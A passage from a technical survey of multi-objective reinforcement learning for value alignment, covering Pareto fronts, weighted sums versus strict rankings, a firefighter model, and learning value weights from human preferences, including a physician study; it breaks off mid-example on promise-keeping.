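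The sets of vectors can grow faster than the number of states. For example, an agent might serve one of two values at each step, scoring (1, 0) for the first or (0, 1) for the second. With γ = 0.5, every sequence of choices has a different total for the first value. The two totals add up to the same number for all sequences of the same length, so a gain on one value is an equal loss on the other, and no sequence dominates another. There are 1,024 undominated vectors after 10 steps and more than a million after 20. If randomising is allowed, the two corners reached by always serving the first value or always serving the second are enough to describe the entire front, because all the other vectors lie on the line between them.

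This example also contradicts Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' claim that Pareto value iteration always finds the vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies in a finite number of iterations. If the agent can keep choosing between the two values forever, the set doubles at every iteration and the calculation never ends. Most of the vectors it finds also belong to plans that take different actions on different visits to the same state, which a protocol cannot do because it gives the same advice each time. The firefighter model avoids both problems because every helpful action lowers the fire, removes a resident, or completes a preparation, so no useful sequence of actions returns to an earlier state. In a world with useful loops, such as a hospital ward that admits new patients every day, a program has to stop once its results are accurate enough.

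Random outcomes increase the work further, because the program has to try every combination of one vector from each possible next state. If each next state has 50 vectors, an action with two possible next states produces 2,500 sums to compare, and one with three produces 125,000.

Fewer vectors can be removed when there are more values, because a plan survives if it is better than each rival on at least one value. By standard probability theory, if 1,000 plans had independent random scores, about 7 would be undominated with two values, 29 with three and 76 with four. Real scores are not independent, so the front is smaller than this when the values mostly agree and larger when they conflict. The 2026 study also includes a driving model with three values (achievement, safety and comfort), for which the same learning program found 14 corner policies, compared with five in the firefighting model.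 The two models differ in other ways too, so the third value may not account for the whole increase.

A program can avoid storing large sets of vectors by combining the rewards into a single number, finding the best policy, and repeating with a different combination. *Heuristic Search for Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning* (2023) calls this the outer-loop approach. Pareto value iteration is an inner-loop method because it handles whole sets of vectors inside each calculation. An outer loop that uses weighted sums needs only an ordinary single-reward solver, but the vectors it finds all lie on the convex part of the front. In the example with three plans, it would never return (0.4, 0.4), even if the fire service refused to choose between plans at random.

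The 2026 firefighter study trained one neural network that takes the weights as an input, so a single round of training covers every choice of weights. Learning the five corners took 120,000 simulated steps. That is a lot of training for a problem one can solve on paper, but the method does not need a list of all states, so it can handle worlds too large for a table.

Anyone who has the full list of states, transitions and scores can use existing software. r-universe's *Solution Methods for Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) is a package for the statistical language R that covers vector-valued dynamic programming, linear programming, policy iteration and weighting, with or without discounting.

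*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that also uses single-reward solvers but can find solutions that are not corners. At each step it gives an upper limit on how far any undiscovered Pareto-optimal solution can be from those already found. A fire service could therefore stop before finding the complete front, once the limit fell below a difference it cared about, for instance 0.01 in alignment.

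## Settling the trade-off with weights or a ranking

A Pareto front narrows the choice of policies, but someone still has to pick one. In the 2026 version of the firefighter model, the five corner policies range from (4.6, 5.4) to (7.8, 4.0), where the first number is the score for professionalism and the second is the score for proximity. An organisation can choose among them by weighting the values, ranking them strictly, or adopting a rule that protects whichever value scores poorly.

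### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each component of the return vector by a weight and adds the results. Since a return is itself a sum over steps, one can apply the weights before or after adding up the steps. If the steps score x₀, x₁, … for one value and y₀, y₁, … for another, then

w₁(x₀ + γx₁ + …) + w₂(y₀ + γy₁ + …) = (w₁x₀ + w₂y₀) + γ(w₁x₁ + w₂y₁) + …

The right-hand side is the return of an ordinary process with the single reward w₁x + w₂y, so any single-reward algorithm can find the best policy. Rodriguez-Soto (2026) shows in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that at least one deterministic policy is then best from every state at once, so an agent that follows it never has a reason to change its plan halfway.

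For the firefighter model, it is easy to work out which weights lead to which policy. In the table, the weight of proximity is always 1.

| Weight of professionalism | Policy with the highest total | Return vector |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.09 | suppress twice | (4.6, 5.4) |
| 0.09 to 0.30 | prepare, suppress twice | (5.7, 5.3) |
| 0.30 to 0.56 | prepare, contain twice, suppress once | (6.7, 5.0) |
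| 0.56 to 2.5 | the same, plus an assessment | (7.6, 4.5) |
| above 2.5 | prepare, assess, contain three times | (7.8, 4.0) |

Two officers who give professionalism weights of 0.6 and 2.4, a fourfold difference, still choose the same policy, so a brigade only has to agree on a range of weights.

Some undominated policies are not optimal under any weights. One deterministic policy contains the fire twice, suppresses it once without equipment and assesses the building, which gives (6.8, 4.6). Its weighted total exceeds that of (6.7, 5.0) only if the professionalism weight is above 4, and that of (7.6, 4.5) only if the weight is below 0.125, so no weight makes it optimal. The point lies inside the convex hull, the shape a string makes when pulled tight around all the achievable vectors. This matters only if the brigade refuses randomised protocols.

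Weights also depend on units. In the earlier choice between the city route and the highway, the city route scores higher overall only if efficiency has more than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability, and doubling the efficiency scores halves that threshold. Weights convert between scales, so anyone who changes a scale has to adjust the weights to keep the same trade-off.

Developers of language models have also used weighted sums, and Vamplew and colleagues describe several examples from 2023 and 2024. Wu and colleagues tuned models on weighted combinations of separate rewards for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues handled 19 objectives, including honesty, verbosity and safety, with weights that changed with the context. Rame and colleagues considered it impractical to learn a whole Pareto set for very large models. They tuned one copy of a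 model for each objective and averaged the copies' parameters, using weights that a user can change without further training.

### Ranking the values strictly

Someone who thinks no amount of comfort can make up for a loss of safety may prefer to rank the values. A lexicographic ranking works like alphabetical order. The policy that does best on the most important value ranks first, and the next value matters only if policies tie on that one.

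*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with four actions and three values. The third value ranks highest, then the first, then the second. The table lists the actions from best to worst by this ranking, with their totals under three sets of weights.

| Rewards | Weights (10, 1, 100) | Weights (3, 1, 4) | Weights (1, 1, 1) |
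|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 8) | 843 | 47 | 15 |
| (1, −2, 8) | 808 | 33 | 7 |
| (5, 3, 2) | 253 | 26 | 10 |
| (5, 4, −1) | −46 | 15 | 8 |

The paper gives the first two sets of weights, and both reproduce the entire ranking. With equal weights, the right action still comes first, but the action that should come second comes last.

It is surprising that weights can do this, because a strict ranking violates continuity, one of the standard axioms behind single-number utilities. Suppose a crew prefers rescuing two residents to rescuing one, and prefers either to the death of a firefighter. Continuity requires that at some risk of a firefighter's death, attempting the double rescue is exactly as good as a safe single rescue. A crew that puts safety strictly first rejects this, since it considers any such risk worse than the safe single rescue. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh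 and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 result by Hausner. If preferences satisfy the other standard axioms (completeness, transitivity and independence) but not continuity, expected utilities can still represent them, but the utilities are vectors compared lexicographically.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues nevertheless proved in 2023 that for any ranking of the values in a finite process, some set of positive weights makes the policies that are best under that ranking optimal. The proof starts with two values and gives the lower-ranked one a weight of 1. A rival policy that does worse on the higher-ranked value may do better on the lower one, which gives a ratio of gain to loss. If the weight of the higher-ranked value exceeds the largest such ratio, no rival's gain can make up for its loss.

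A largest ratio exists because a finite process has only finitely many deterministic policies. Randomising between policies does not raise this ratio, because it shrinks gains and losses by the same factor. For three or more values, we first find weights for the lower-ranked values, use them to combine those values into a single reward, and then repeat the argument with the next value up.

In the three-state fire with γ = 0.5, the returns on professionalism and proximity are (1.0, 0.3) for preparing first and (−0.6, 1.0) for going straight in, the only other deterministic policy. If professionalism ranks strictly first, preparing first is the better policy. Going straight in gains 0.7 on proximity and loses 1.6 on professionalism, so a weighted sum also favors preparing first whenever the professionalism weight is more than 0.7/1.6 = 0.4375 times the proximity weight. The value that ranks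 first can therefore have less than half the weight of the other, so one cannot infer a ranking from the weights.

### Why the weights belong to one world

The theorem concerns only the best policies. Rodriguez-Soto calls a utility function quasi-representative if it has the same best policies as a ranking, and representative if it also orders all the other policies the same way. No utility function represents a lexicographic ranking over all policies.

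Rodriguez-Soto illustrates this for weighted sums with three actions that earn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the first value ranks higher. The example compares (1, 0) with (0.999, 0.001), but weights of 0.9 and 0.1 order that pair correctly. A better comparison is with a policy that takes the third action 99% of the time and the second action otherwise, which yields (0.99, 1). The ranking places (1, 0) above it, but a weighted sum does so only if the first weight is more than 100 times the second. For a policy that yields (0.999, 1), the first weight must be more than 1,000 times the second, and the required ratio grows without limit as the policy's first value approaches 1. Any positive weights still give the highest score to the best action, (1, 1).

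This becomes a practical problem when the options change. If the top action in the table of four becomes unavailable, the ranking selects (1, −2, 8), whereas equal weights select (5, 3, 2). Adding an option can also make the weights and the ranking disagree. Suppose the firefighter at the door could make a quick equipment check, with a return vector of (0.99, 0.9). Compared with full preparation, the check loses 0.01 on professionalism and gains 0.6 on proximity. The professionalism weight now has to exceed 60, instead of 0.4375, for full preparation to be chosen. Limiting scores to the range from −1 to +1 does not help, because the loss can still be arbitrarily small. No set of weights reproduces the ranking in every world, so the designer has to recompute the weights whenever the model changes.

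### From a ranking to a reward

The 2023 paper turns the theorem into an algorithm for designing an agent's rewards. It treats the agent's own goal as one more value, achievement, which may not rank first. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the policies that are best for some set of positive weights, along with their return vectors.
2. Sort these policies by the ranking and take the first, which the paper calls the ethical policy.
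3. Find weights that give the ethical policy a higher total than every other policy on the list, by at least a small margin ε. The weight of achievement stays at 1.

The last step is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which the goal and constraints are all weighted sums. Because providing rewards may use up the designer's resources, the program minimises the ethical policy's total. In the three-state fire, with proximity as the firefighter's own goal, it would set the professionalism weight just above 0.4375. At 0.44, preparing first has a total of 0.740, and going straight in has a total of 0.736. A program that learns from noisy experience can easily miss a gap this small, so the choice of ε matters.

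After the second step, the designer already has the desired policy and could install it. The weights are useful when the agent has to learn for itself, because an ordinary single-reward program that uses them will learn the ethical policy.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried this on a simulated car in a small grid of streets. Two pedestrians move partly at random, and some cells are bumpy. For achievement, the car earns 14 on arrival and loses 1 on each step before that. It loses 10 on safety for hitting a pedestrian and 10 on comfort for driving over a bump. The ranking was safety, then comfort, then achievement.

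The first step produced 14 policies. The ethical policy reaches the destination without hitting anyone or driving over a bump, and scores 6 for achievement and 0 for both comfort and safety. The policy that maximises achievement alone scores 10 for achievement, −20 for comfort and −7.5 for safety. (The paper's discussion swaps the last two figures.) If these scores are plain totals, the second policy gets the car there four steps sooner, but it drives over two bumps and hits 0.75 pedestrians per trip on average. The linear program returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. With those weights, a basic learning program learned the ethical policy.

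Safety ranks first but has the smallest weight. At that weight, 0.55, hitting a pedestrian lowers the car's score by 5.5 points, as much as five and a half extra steps would. This penalty is enough to make the car avoid pedestrians on the streets in the experiment. On a street where avoiding a pedestrian took a six-step detour, a car with the same weights would score higher by hitting the pedestrian.

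Nothing in the linear program required such a low safety weight. The ethical policy scores 0 for safety and comfort, so its total is 6 whatever their weights, and a safety weight of 100 would have been just as good by the paper's criterion. It would also have protected pedestrians on many more streets, though not on every conceivable one.

The journal version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), again combines multi-objective learning with linear programming and uses a car with the same three values. It also reports that the car's ethical behaviour changes with the order of the values. If achievement ranked above comfort, for example, the car would presumably drive over bumps to save time.

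### What the guarantee costs

The 2023 paper measured computing time on artificial grid worlds with two to nine values and two to nine cells along each side. Each value adds a dimension to the grid, so the number of states grows with the number of values. These are the average times for grids with seven cells along each side:

| Values | States | Time in seconds | Milliseconds per state |
|---|---|---|---|
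| 4 | 2,401 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 117,649 | 696 | 5.9 |
| 7 | 823,543 | 17,272 | 21 |

The largest case in this table took 4.8 hours on a 12-core machine. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues conclude that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of values, but most of the increase in the table comes from the number of states. From four to seven values, the number of states grows 343-fold and the time per state about ninefold. Almost all the tests with more than seven values took over ten hours. Vamplew and colleagues point out that covering Schwartz's theory of basic human values would take ten objectives, while most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for a few.

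The first step takes nearly all the time. Sorting the policies and solving the linear program took less than 0.02 seconds even with seven values. If an organisation changes its ranking but the world stays the same, it can therefore get new weights almost at once. For worlds too large for exact methods, Rodriguez-Soto cites a 2025 paper by Mayoral-Macau and colleagues that uses deep reinforcement learning to find weights whose best policies come close to the top-ranked one.

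### Tolerances, thresholds and the worst-served value

A brigade that ranks professionalism strictly first has to reject the quick equipment check, giving up 0.6 on proximity to gain 0.01 on professionalism. Few people would want that trade. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows a tolerance for each value except the last. The method keeps every policy whose return on the top value is within the tolerance of the best return, then compares the remaining policies on the next value. With a tolerance of 0.05 on professionalism, the brigade chooses the quick check.

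An optimiser will use all the tolerance it is given. In the original three-state world, without the quick check, the same tolerance of 0.05 makes it best to go straight in on 3% of occasions, because each percentage point lowers professionalism by 0.016 and raises proximity by 0.007.

A threshold protects a value only up to a fixed level. If the brigade requires at least 5.0 on proximity and then maximises professionalism, it gets (6.7, 5.0). If it requires 5.1, the best deterministic policy gives (5.9, 5.1), which is not optimal under any weights. A randomised policy does better, with about (6.4, 5.1), so a small change in the threshold can make randomising worthwhile. Shakerinava and colleagues note that optimal policies under a strict ranking keep many desirable properties of single-reward policies, while those under constraints on expected returns do not.

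Maximin protects whichever value has the lowest score. Vamplew and colleagues describe two gentler rules from research on fairness between people that can also apply to values. The generalised Gini function sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. Nash welfare multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one score near zero makes the whole result small. The table applies all these rules to the deterministic policies in the firefighter model. The last column gives each rule's choice after doubling the proximity scale, with the vectors still in the original units.

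| Rule | What it protects | Choice | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | the total | (7.6, 4.5) | (6.7, 5.0) |
| Professionalism first | professionalism at any cost | (7.8, 4.0) | the same |
| Proximity first | proximity at any cost | (4.6, 5.4) | the same |
| Proximity at least 5.0, then professionalism | proximity up to 5.0 | (6.7, 5.0) | the same, if the threshold doubles too |
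| Maximin | the lower score | (5.7, 5.3) | (7.8, 4.0) |
| Gini, weights 2 and 1 | mainly the lower score | (6.7, 5.0) | (7.6, 4.5) |
| Nash welfare | both scores from falling near zero | (7.6, 4.5) | the same |

Maximin is especially sensitive to units because it compares scores for different values to find the lowest. Doubling the proximity scale changes the selected policy to the one with the least proximity of the five corners. Under Nash welfare, doubling one scale doubles every policy's product and leaves their ranking unchanged. But Nash welfare needs positive scores, because on a scale from −1 to +1, two complete failures would multiply to +1, the same as two complete successes.

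Strict maximin can also stop an agent from acting. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, argue that with dozens of values almost any action harms at least one of them, so maximin usually favours doing nothing. They propose rules that penalise losses heavily but let large enough gains outweigh them. One rule converts each score x to ln(x + 1) if it is positive and to 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise, then adds the results. Fully serving a value (+1) contributes 0.69, and fully violating one (−1) contributes −1.72. An action that fully serves two values and fully violates a third totals −0.33, so the agent does nothing, which scores 0. If the action fully serves three values and fully violates one, it totals 0.36 and the agent acts. Maximin would choose to do nothing both times. In tests on small grid worlds,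 agents using this rule learned faster than those using an existing method based on thresholds.

Unlike weighted sums, all these nonlinear rules have to be applied to the whole return rather than to each step, so the best plan can seem wrong halfway through. Suppose a first step earns (0, 3), after which the agent chooses between (3, 0) and (1, 1). Under maximin, the better plan at the start is to choose (3, 0), because the totals are then (3, 3) instead of (1, 4). But an agent that reconsiders after the first step and looks only at future rewards will prefer (1, 1). Rodriguez-Soto calls policies like the original plan contradictory. Weighted sums and strict rankings do not cause this problem.

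A nonlinear rule may even have no best policy when policies can be random. Rodriguez-Soto showed that this can happen even if the rule always ranks a policy above any it dominates, which is all that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume in *Bridging the Gap*. In the counterexample, one action earns (1, 0) and another earns (0, 1). The rule adds half the first score to the second, plus a bonus of 1 if the first score is above zero. Taking the first action with probability 0.1 gives 1.95, and lowering the probability to 0.01 gives 1.995. At probability 0, the bonus disappears and the result is 1. No policy is best because taking the first action slightly less often, but with probability still above 0, improves any policy that earns the bonus.

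The bonus causes the trouble because it makes the rule discontinuous. Rodriguez-Soto proves that if a continuous rule is applied to expected returns, a best policy exists for each starting state of a finite process. Finding that policy can still be hard. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an algorithm that comes provably close to the best expected utility for smooth rules with a fixed number of rewards. Its policies can change over time, and in experiments they sometimes did substantially better than those from other methods.

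## Learning the scores and the weights from people's preferences

In the examples so far, modellers wrote the alignment functions by hand and an organisation supplied the weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to learn the functions and the weights from people's judgements and behaviour. One of their two papers from 2026 deals with individuals and the other with whole societies. Both use versions of the firefighter model with simulated people.

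### A decision process with named values

The paper on individuals calls its model a Markov Value Decision Process. Mathematically this is the process of Lemma 1 with the value names included, and its rewards depend only on the state and the action. The new part is a set of assumptions about the people whose values the process describes:

1. The alignment of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) with a value is the sum of a reward over its steps.
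2. A weighted sum of these alignments represents a person's preferences between trajectories. No weight is negative, so a person can be indifferent to a value but never wants to demote it.
3. Artificial agents that choose rationally by this weighted sum can reproduce people's value-based decisions. Other considerations only break ties.

The third assumption is that firefighters make the same decisions as a program that adds up scores would, even if they don't add up scores in their heads. The researchers still have to test this hypothesis in real settings.

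A weighted sum turns the reward vector into a single reward, so the researchers can use existing methods for learning one reward function. They learn the scores for each value first and then the weights.

### Fitting the scores to graded comparisons

To learn the scores, the method asks experts to compare pairs of trajectories, including poor ones, and to grade how much better one serves the value than the other. Watching someone who acts for a single value would provide less information. If a firefighter always prepares the equipment, an observer learns that preparing is better than entering and better than waiting, but not how entering compares with waiting.

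The grade y comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If A(τ) and A(τ′) are the alignments of two trajectories, then

y = exp(A(τ)) / [exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ′))].

Equal alignments give a grade of 0.5. In the three-state fire example without discounting, preparing first totals 1.4 for professionalism and going straight in totals −0.6, so the grade is 0.88. For proximity, the totals are 0.8 and 1, so the grade is 0.45. Here y is a fixed measure of how much better τ is, although statisticians usually read it as the probability that someone prefers τ.

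A neural network then proposes a score for every step. Adding up its scores and putting the totals into the same formula gives a predicted grade p for each pair. Training reduces the loss

L = − average over all pairs of [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

For the pair graded 0.88, the loss is 0.69 if the network predicts 0.5, 0.37 if it predicts 0.88, and 0.56 if it predicts 0.99. The loss is therefore lowest when the network matches the size of the difference. If the expert had said only "the first is better", y would be 1, and the loss would keep falling as the network predicted an ever larger difference.

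Solving the formula for the difference shows why grades are so informative:

A(τ) − A(τ′) = ln(y / (1 − y)).

A grade of 0.88 corresponds to a difference of 2.0. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories, the grades determine every total up to a shared constant. They also prove that this constant doesn't matter, since adding it to every trajectory's total changes no preference. Multiplying the scores for all values by a common factor is also harmless, but scaling one value's scores and not another's would change what the weights mean.

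It is unrealistic to expect experts to produce grades like 0.88. The paper suggests having them rate each trajectory on a scale, say from 1 to 5, and using those ratings in the formula instead of the alignments. One rating point then becomes the unit for every value, which brings back the problem that scales with the same endpoints can have different units.

In the experiments, a computer calculated the grades from known scores. For the multi-floor version of the firefighter model, the network learned from 10,000 pairs of trajectories. The second test used 7,000 pairs from a part of Shanghai's road network with 714 segments. Its three values were sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time).

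The researchers then checked 1,000 random pairs of trajectories under various weights to see whether the learned scores gave the same overall preference as the true ones. The preferences matched in at least 98.7% of cases for the firefighters and in 100% for the roads.

The perfect result on the roads is less impressive than it looks because the network's three inputs for each segment (fuel use, comfort cost and travel time) were exactly the three true scores. To learn sustainability, it only had to pick out fuel use and ignore the other two. The paper also proves that when scores are a weighted sum of known features, one more trajectory than there are features can be enough if the trajectories are chosen well, so four routes could have been enough here. The firefighter scores are a harder test because they follow rules that depend on the situation.

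### Inferring the weights from behaviour

The method learns the weights with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour. It starts with guessed weights, computes the policy that follows from them, and counts how often this policy would take each action in each state. It then compares these counts with the observed person's.

For a weighted sum, the correction has a simple meaning. The change in each weight is proportional to

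the person's average total on that value − the computed policy's average total on that value.

If the person achieves more professionalism than the computed policy does, the weight on professionalism rises. The weights stop changing when the person's total for each value matches the policy's.

The researchers tested this on simulated firefighters with six pairs of weights, from all proximity to all professionalism, and recovered each weight to within 0.002, even when using the learned scores. However, they calculated the visit counts directly from the agents' true policies. An observer of real firefighters would have to estimate these counts from a limited number of rescues.

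The firefighters' mistakes were also informative, because their policies gave every action some probability and better actions a higher one. In the three-state fire, suppose the probability of each plan is proportional to the exponential of its weighted total, and the weights add up to 1. A crew that gives professionalism a weight of 0.2 then prepares first 56% of the time, and a crew that gives it 0.8 does so 83% of the time. An observer can infer each crew's weights from these frequencies. If both crews always chose the better plan, both would always prepare first, and the observer could conclude only that each gives professionalism a weight above 0.09.

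Inferring a weight from people's choices requires knowing how erratic those choices are. If the crew with a weight of 0.8 chose twice as erratically, halving the effect of every difference in totals, it would prepare first 69% of the time. A program set for the usual amount of noise would then infer a weight of 0.45, because it would wrongly attribute the extra inconsistency to concern about proximity.

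### When different weights produce the same behaviour

In the Shanghai simulation, drivers always took their best route, and the method often failed to recover the weights. The last column shows how often the learned value system agreed with the true one on random pairs of trajectories. Weights are listed in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| True weights | Recovered weights | Agreement |
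|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 98.3% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.409, 0.017, 0.574) | 98.1% |

The first driver does not care about sustainability at all, but the method gives sustainability a weight of 0.148. It also gives comfort and efficiency almost equal weights, although efficiency matters twice as much as comfort to this driver. The recovered weights still lead to the same routes. Average sustainability is −6.795 with the recovered weights and −6.798 with the driver's actual weights, and average efficiency is −4.817 and −4.819 respectively.

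Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between fuel use and travel time. If the two were exactly proportional, then in suitable units only the sum of their weights would affect choices, so observing choices could not show how that sum is split. The table fits this explanation. In the third row, for example, the two true weights add up to 0.67 and the two recovered weights to 0.68, but the method shifts some of the weight from sustainability to efficiency.

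Besides correlation, a probable cause is that the best policy usually stays best over a range of weights, as the firefighter fronts showed. We can therefore infer only that range from a driver who never makes a mistake.

The error would matter if the city changed. Suppose a new road scores 0.2 higher for efficiency than the first driver's usual route, 0.8 lower for sustainability and the same for comfort. The driver would take it, for a gain of 0.67 × 0.2 = 0.134. Under the recovered weights, the change would be 0.447 × 0.2 − 0.148 × 0.8 = −0.029, so a planner who relied on them would expect the driver to keep to the usual route. The planner would therefore underestimate the traffic on the new road and the fuel that traffic burns.

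Asking people questions can distinguish between sets of weights that their ordinary behaviour does not. In *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022), a program keeps a probability for every possible set of weights and shows an expert two trajectories to compare, looking for pairs where either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights. A good question for the Shanghai driver would be whether they prefer a fast route or one that saves fuel.

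In one test, the program controlled an agent on a small grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. After 10 questions it reliably saved everyone, and after 25 it also spent about the preferred amount of time at the extinguisher. However, the pairs came from the program's own recent behaviour, so the questions could not cover a kind of plan it had never tried.

The "expert" in this test was a fixed rule with a strict ranking. It preferred the trajectory with more people saved and used the extinguisher only to break ties. A weighted sum still produced suitable behaviour, as expected from the 2023 theorem on rankings, but the learned weights imply a trade-off that the rule does not allow.

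### Grouping a society by its weights

In the paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues study how many value systems a population holds. One value system per person describes everyone most accurately, while a single one for everyone is the shortest description. They look for something in between, with one shared set of scores and a separate set of weights for each group.

Two measures express this compromise. Representativeness is the share of a person's preferences that the group's value system predicts correctly, averaged over everyone. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree, so it is low when two groups are nearly duplicates. The method tries to minimise

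(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness).

Each simulated person compares pairs of trajectories, saying which one serves each value better and which one they prefer overall. The program assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall preferences, then adjusts the scores and weights to fit the answers, and repeats. It gives priority to fitting the answers about individual values. Meanwhile, the program trains a policy for each group and asks new questions about the trajectories these policies produce.

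These answers are only "the first", "the second" or "equal", with no grades. Answering this way is easier for people, but the proofs in the paper on individuals then no longer guarantee the right distances between scores.

The researchers compared the method with their own earlier grouping method, which learns from a fixed set of answers and never asks about new behaviour, and with a method by Mu, Luan and Jia (2024). The 2024 method asks new questions but does not form groups, so the researchers added a grouping step afterwards. They ran each method 10 times on the firefighter model, with 15 people and five true value systems, and on the car model with pedestrians and bumps, with 28 people and 14 true value systems.

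| Method | Firefighters: representativeness | Groups | Hypervolume | Car: representativeness | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers only | 0.915 | 2 | 0 | 0.771 | 1 to 5 |
| Mu, Luan and Jia | 0.922 | 2 to 4 | 35.35 | 0.890 | 5 to 9 |
| New method | 0.968 | 4 or 5 | 38.98 | 0.908 | 4 to 6 |

The new method was clearly better on the firefighters. Its advantage on the car was only 1.8 percentage points, and single runs typically varied by 1.3 points. It also learned the meaning of comfort poorly in the car model, contradicting about a quarter of people's judgements on which trajectory was more comfortable. (The 2024 method contradicted about 35%.)

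In the hypervolume column, policies trained on the true firefighter scores reach 40.52. The method with fixed answers predicted 91.5% of preferences, almost as many as the competing 2024 method, yet its policies had a hypervolume of 0, meaning none of them scored above zero on both values. Training pushes a policy toward whatever the learned scores rate highly, including behaviour they overrate in situations that the comparisons never covered. Good predictions about a fixed set of trajectories are therefore weak evidence that the learned scores are safe to act on.

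Identification also remained a problem. In some runs, the new method found two groups that had different weights but the same policy. In the firefighter model, on average only 47% of the groups' weights led to a policy exactly on the true front, although most of the other policies came close.

The method also requires far more answers than people could give. Under the published settings for the firefighters, 11 of the 15 people each compare 300 pairs in each of 400 rounds. That makes 1.32 million comparisons, or an average of 88,000 per person, and each comparison requires three answers. At ten seconds a comparison, each person would need about six full working weeks. Still, people only have to answer for their own preferences, whereas the 2024 method requires someone who can answer for any set of weights, including ones that nobody holds.

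### Simulated agents and human participants

In both papers, the agents were computer simulations that followed the assumptions under test. Every agent shared the same true scores, added them up over steps, and combined them with fixed weights. The experiments therefore show that the methods can recover such a value system from enough data, but they cannot show that people have one.

A person who violates the assumptions may still seem to fit them. Suppose a firefighter judges each rescue by the lower of its two scores. In the 2026 version of the firefighter model, this maximin rule selects the policy with scores (5.7, 5.3). A weighted sum selects the same policy only if proximity has more than three times the weight of professionalism. The program would match the firefighter's behaviour perfectly, but it would describe the firefighter as strongly favouring proximity when they actually treat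 the two values even-handedly.

Weights may also change with the situation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention a driver who generally cares most about efficiency but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas. A single set of weights can only average these two priorities.

Studies with human participants are rare. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, applied the earlier grouping method to 3,492 choices between train routes by 388 travellers in Switzerland. The method placed most of the travellers in a group whose value system centred on comfort. The travellers made these choices in a survey, but the researchers derived the judgements about single values from their own definitions of the values. The study therefore tested how well weights describe travellers, but not whether travellers agree on what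 comfort means.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have designed user studies for learning alignment functions for the four principles of bioethics. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the weights that 25 physicians give to these principles. Each physician chose between two defensible recommendations in 50 written cases, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. Each recommendation was labelled as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or not affecting (0) each principle, but the physicians did not see these labels.

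If p is the probability of choosing the first recommendation, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = sum over principles of weight × (label of first − label of second).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum inside it. Suppose an involuntary hold promotes non-maleficence and beneficence and violates autonomy and justice, while discharge promotes autonomy, violates non-maleficence and leaves the other two unaffected. Subtracting the scores for discharge from those for the hold gives +2 for non-maleficence, +1 for beneficence, −2 for autonomy and −1 for justice. With equal weights, these differences cancel, and the physician is equally likely to choose either option. Raising the weight of autonomy by 0.5 lowers the probability of a hold to 27%.

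The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither recommendation won more than 70% of the panel. As a group, they gave autonomy more weight than justice or non-maleficence. A statistical test rejected equal weights for 11 of the 25 physicians. The other 14 may weigh the principles equally, or 50 choices may be too few to show a difference.

Chandak and colleagues also fitted the model to 12 language models, most of which fell within the physicians' range. Unlike the panel, each model gave nearly the same answer every time, even in cases that split the physicians. Everyone who consults the same model therefore gets that model's priorities rather than the range they might hear from several doctors.

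The labels were less certain than the method requires. When eight physicians labelled the cases again, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the labels on average. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician thought a recommendation left a principle unaffected and the other thought the principle was affected. This weakens the claim that people in medicine nearly agree on what values mean. It also makes the weights harder to interpret, because a physician who seems to care little about justice may think that few of these cases involve it.

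The train travellers and the physicians made one-off choices, so neither study tests the assumption that alignment adds up over the steps of a course of action. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried their approach on real data about sequences of decisions.

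## What a sum of step scores cannot express

The construction calculates a path's alignment with one value by adding up the discounted scores of its steps. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make a similar assumption about people. Barez and Torr average the scores instead, and warn in a footnote that preferences may not be additive. If alignment is additive, a step at a given point in a path contributes the same amount whatever the agent did earlier, unless the state records it, but for many values the contribution does depend on what the agent did earlier.

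### Keeping a promise

A fire officer promises the residents of either flat 1 or flat 2 that the crew will come for them first. A few minutes later, the crew chooses which flat to go to first. The state records the fire, the residents and the equipment, but not the promise. To be trustworthy, the crew should go first to the flat the officer named.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the scores for making each promise, and g₁ and g₂ the scores for going to each flat. The possible totals are

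promise kept: p₁ + γg₁ or p₂ + γg₂

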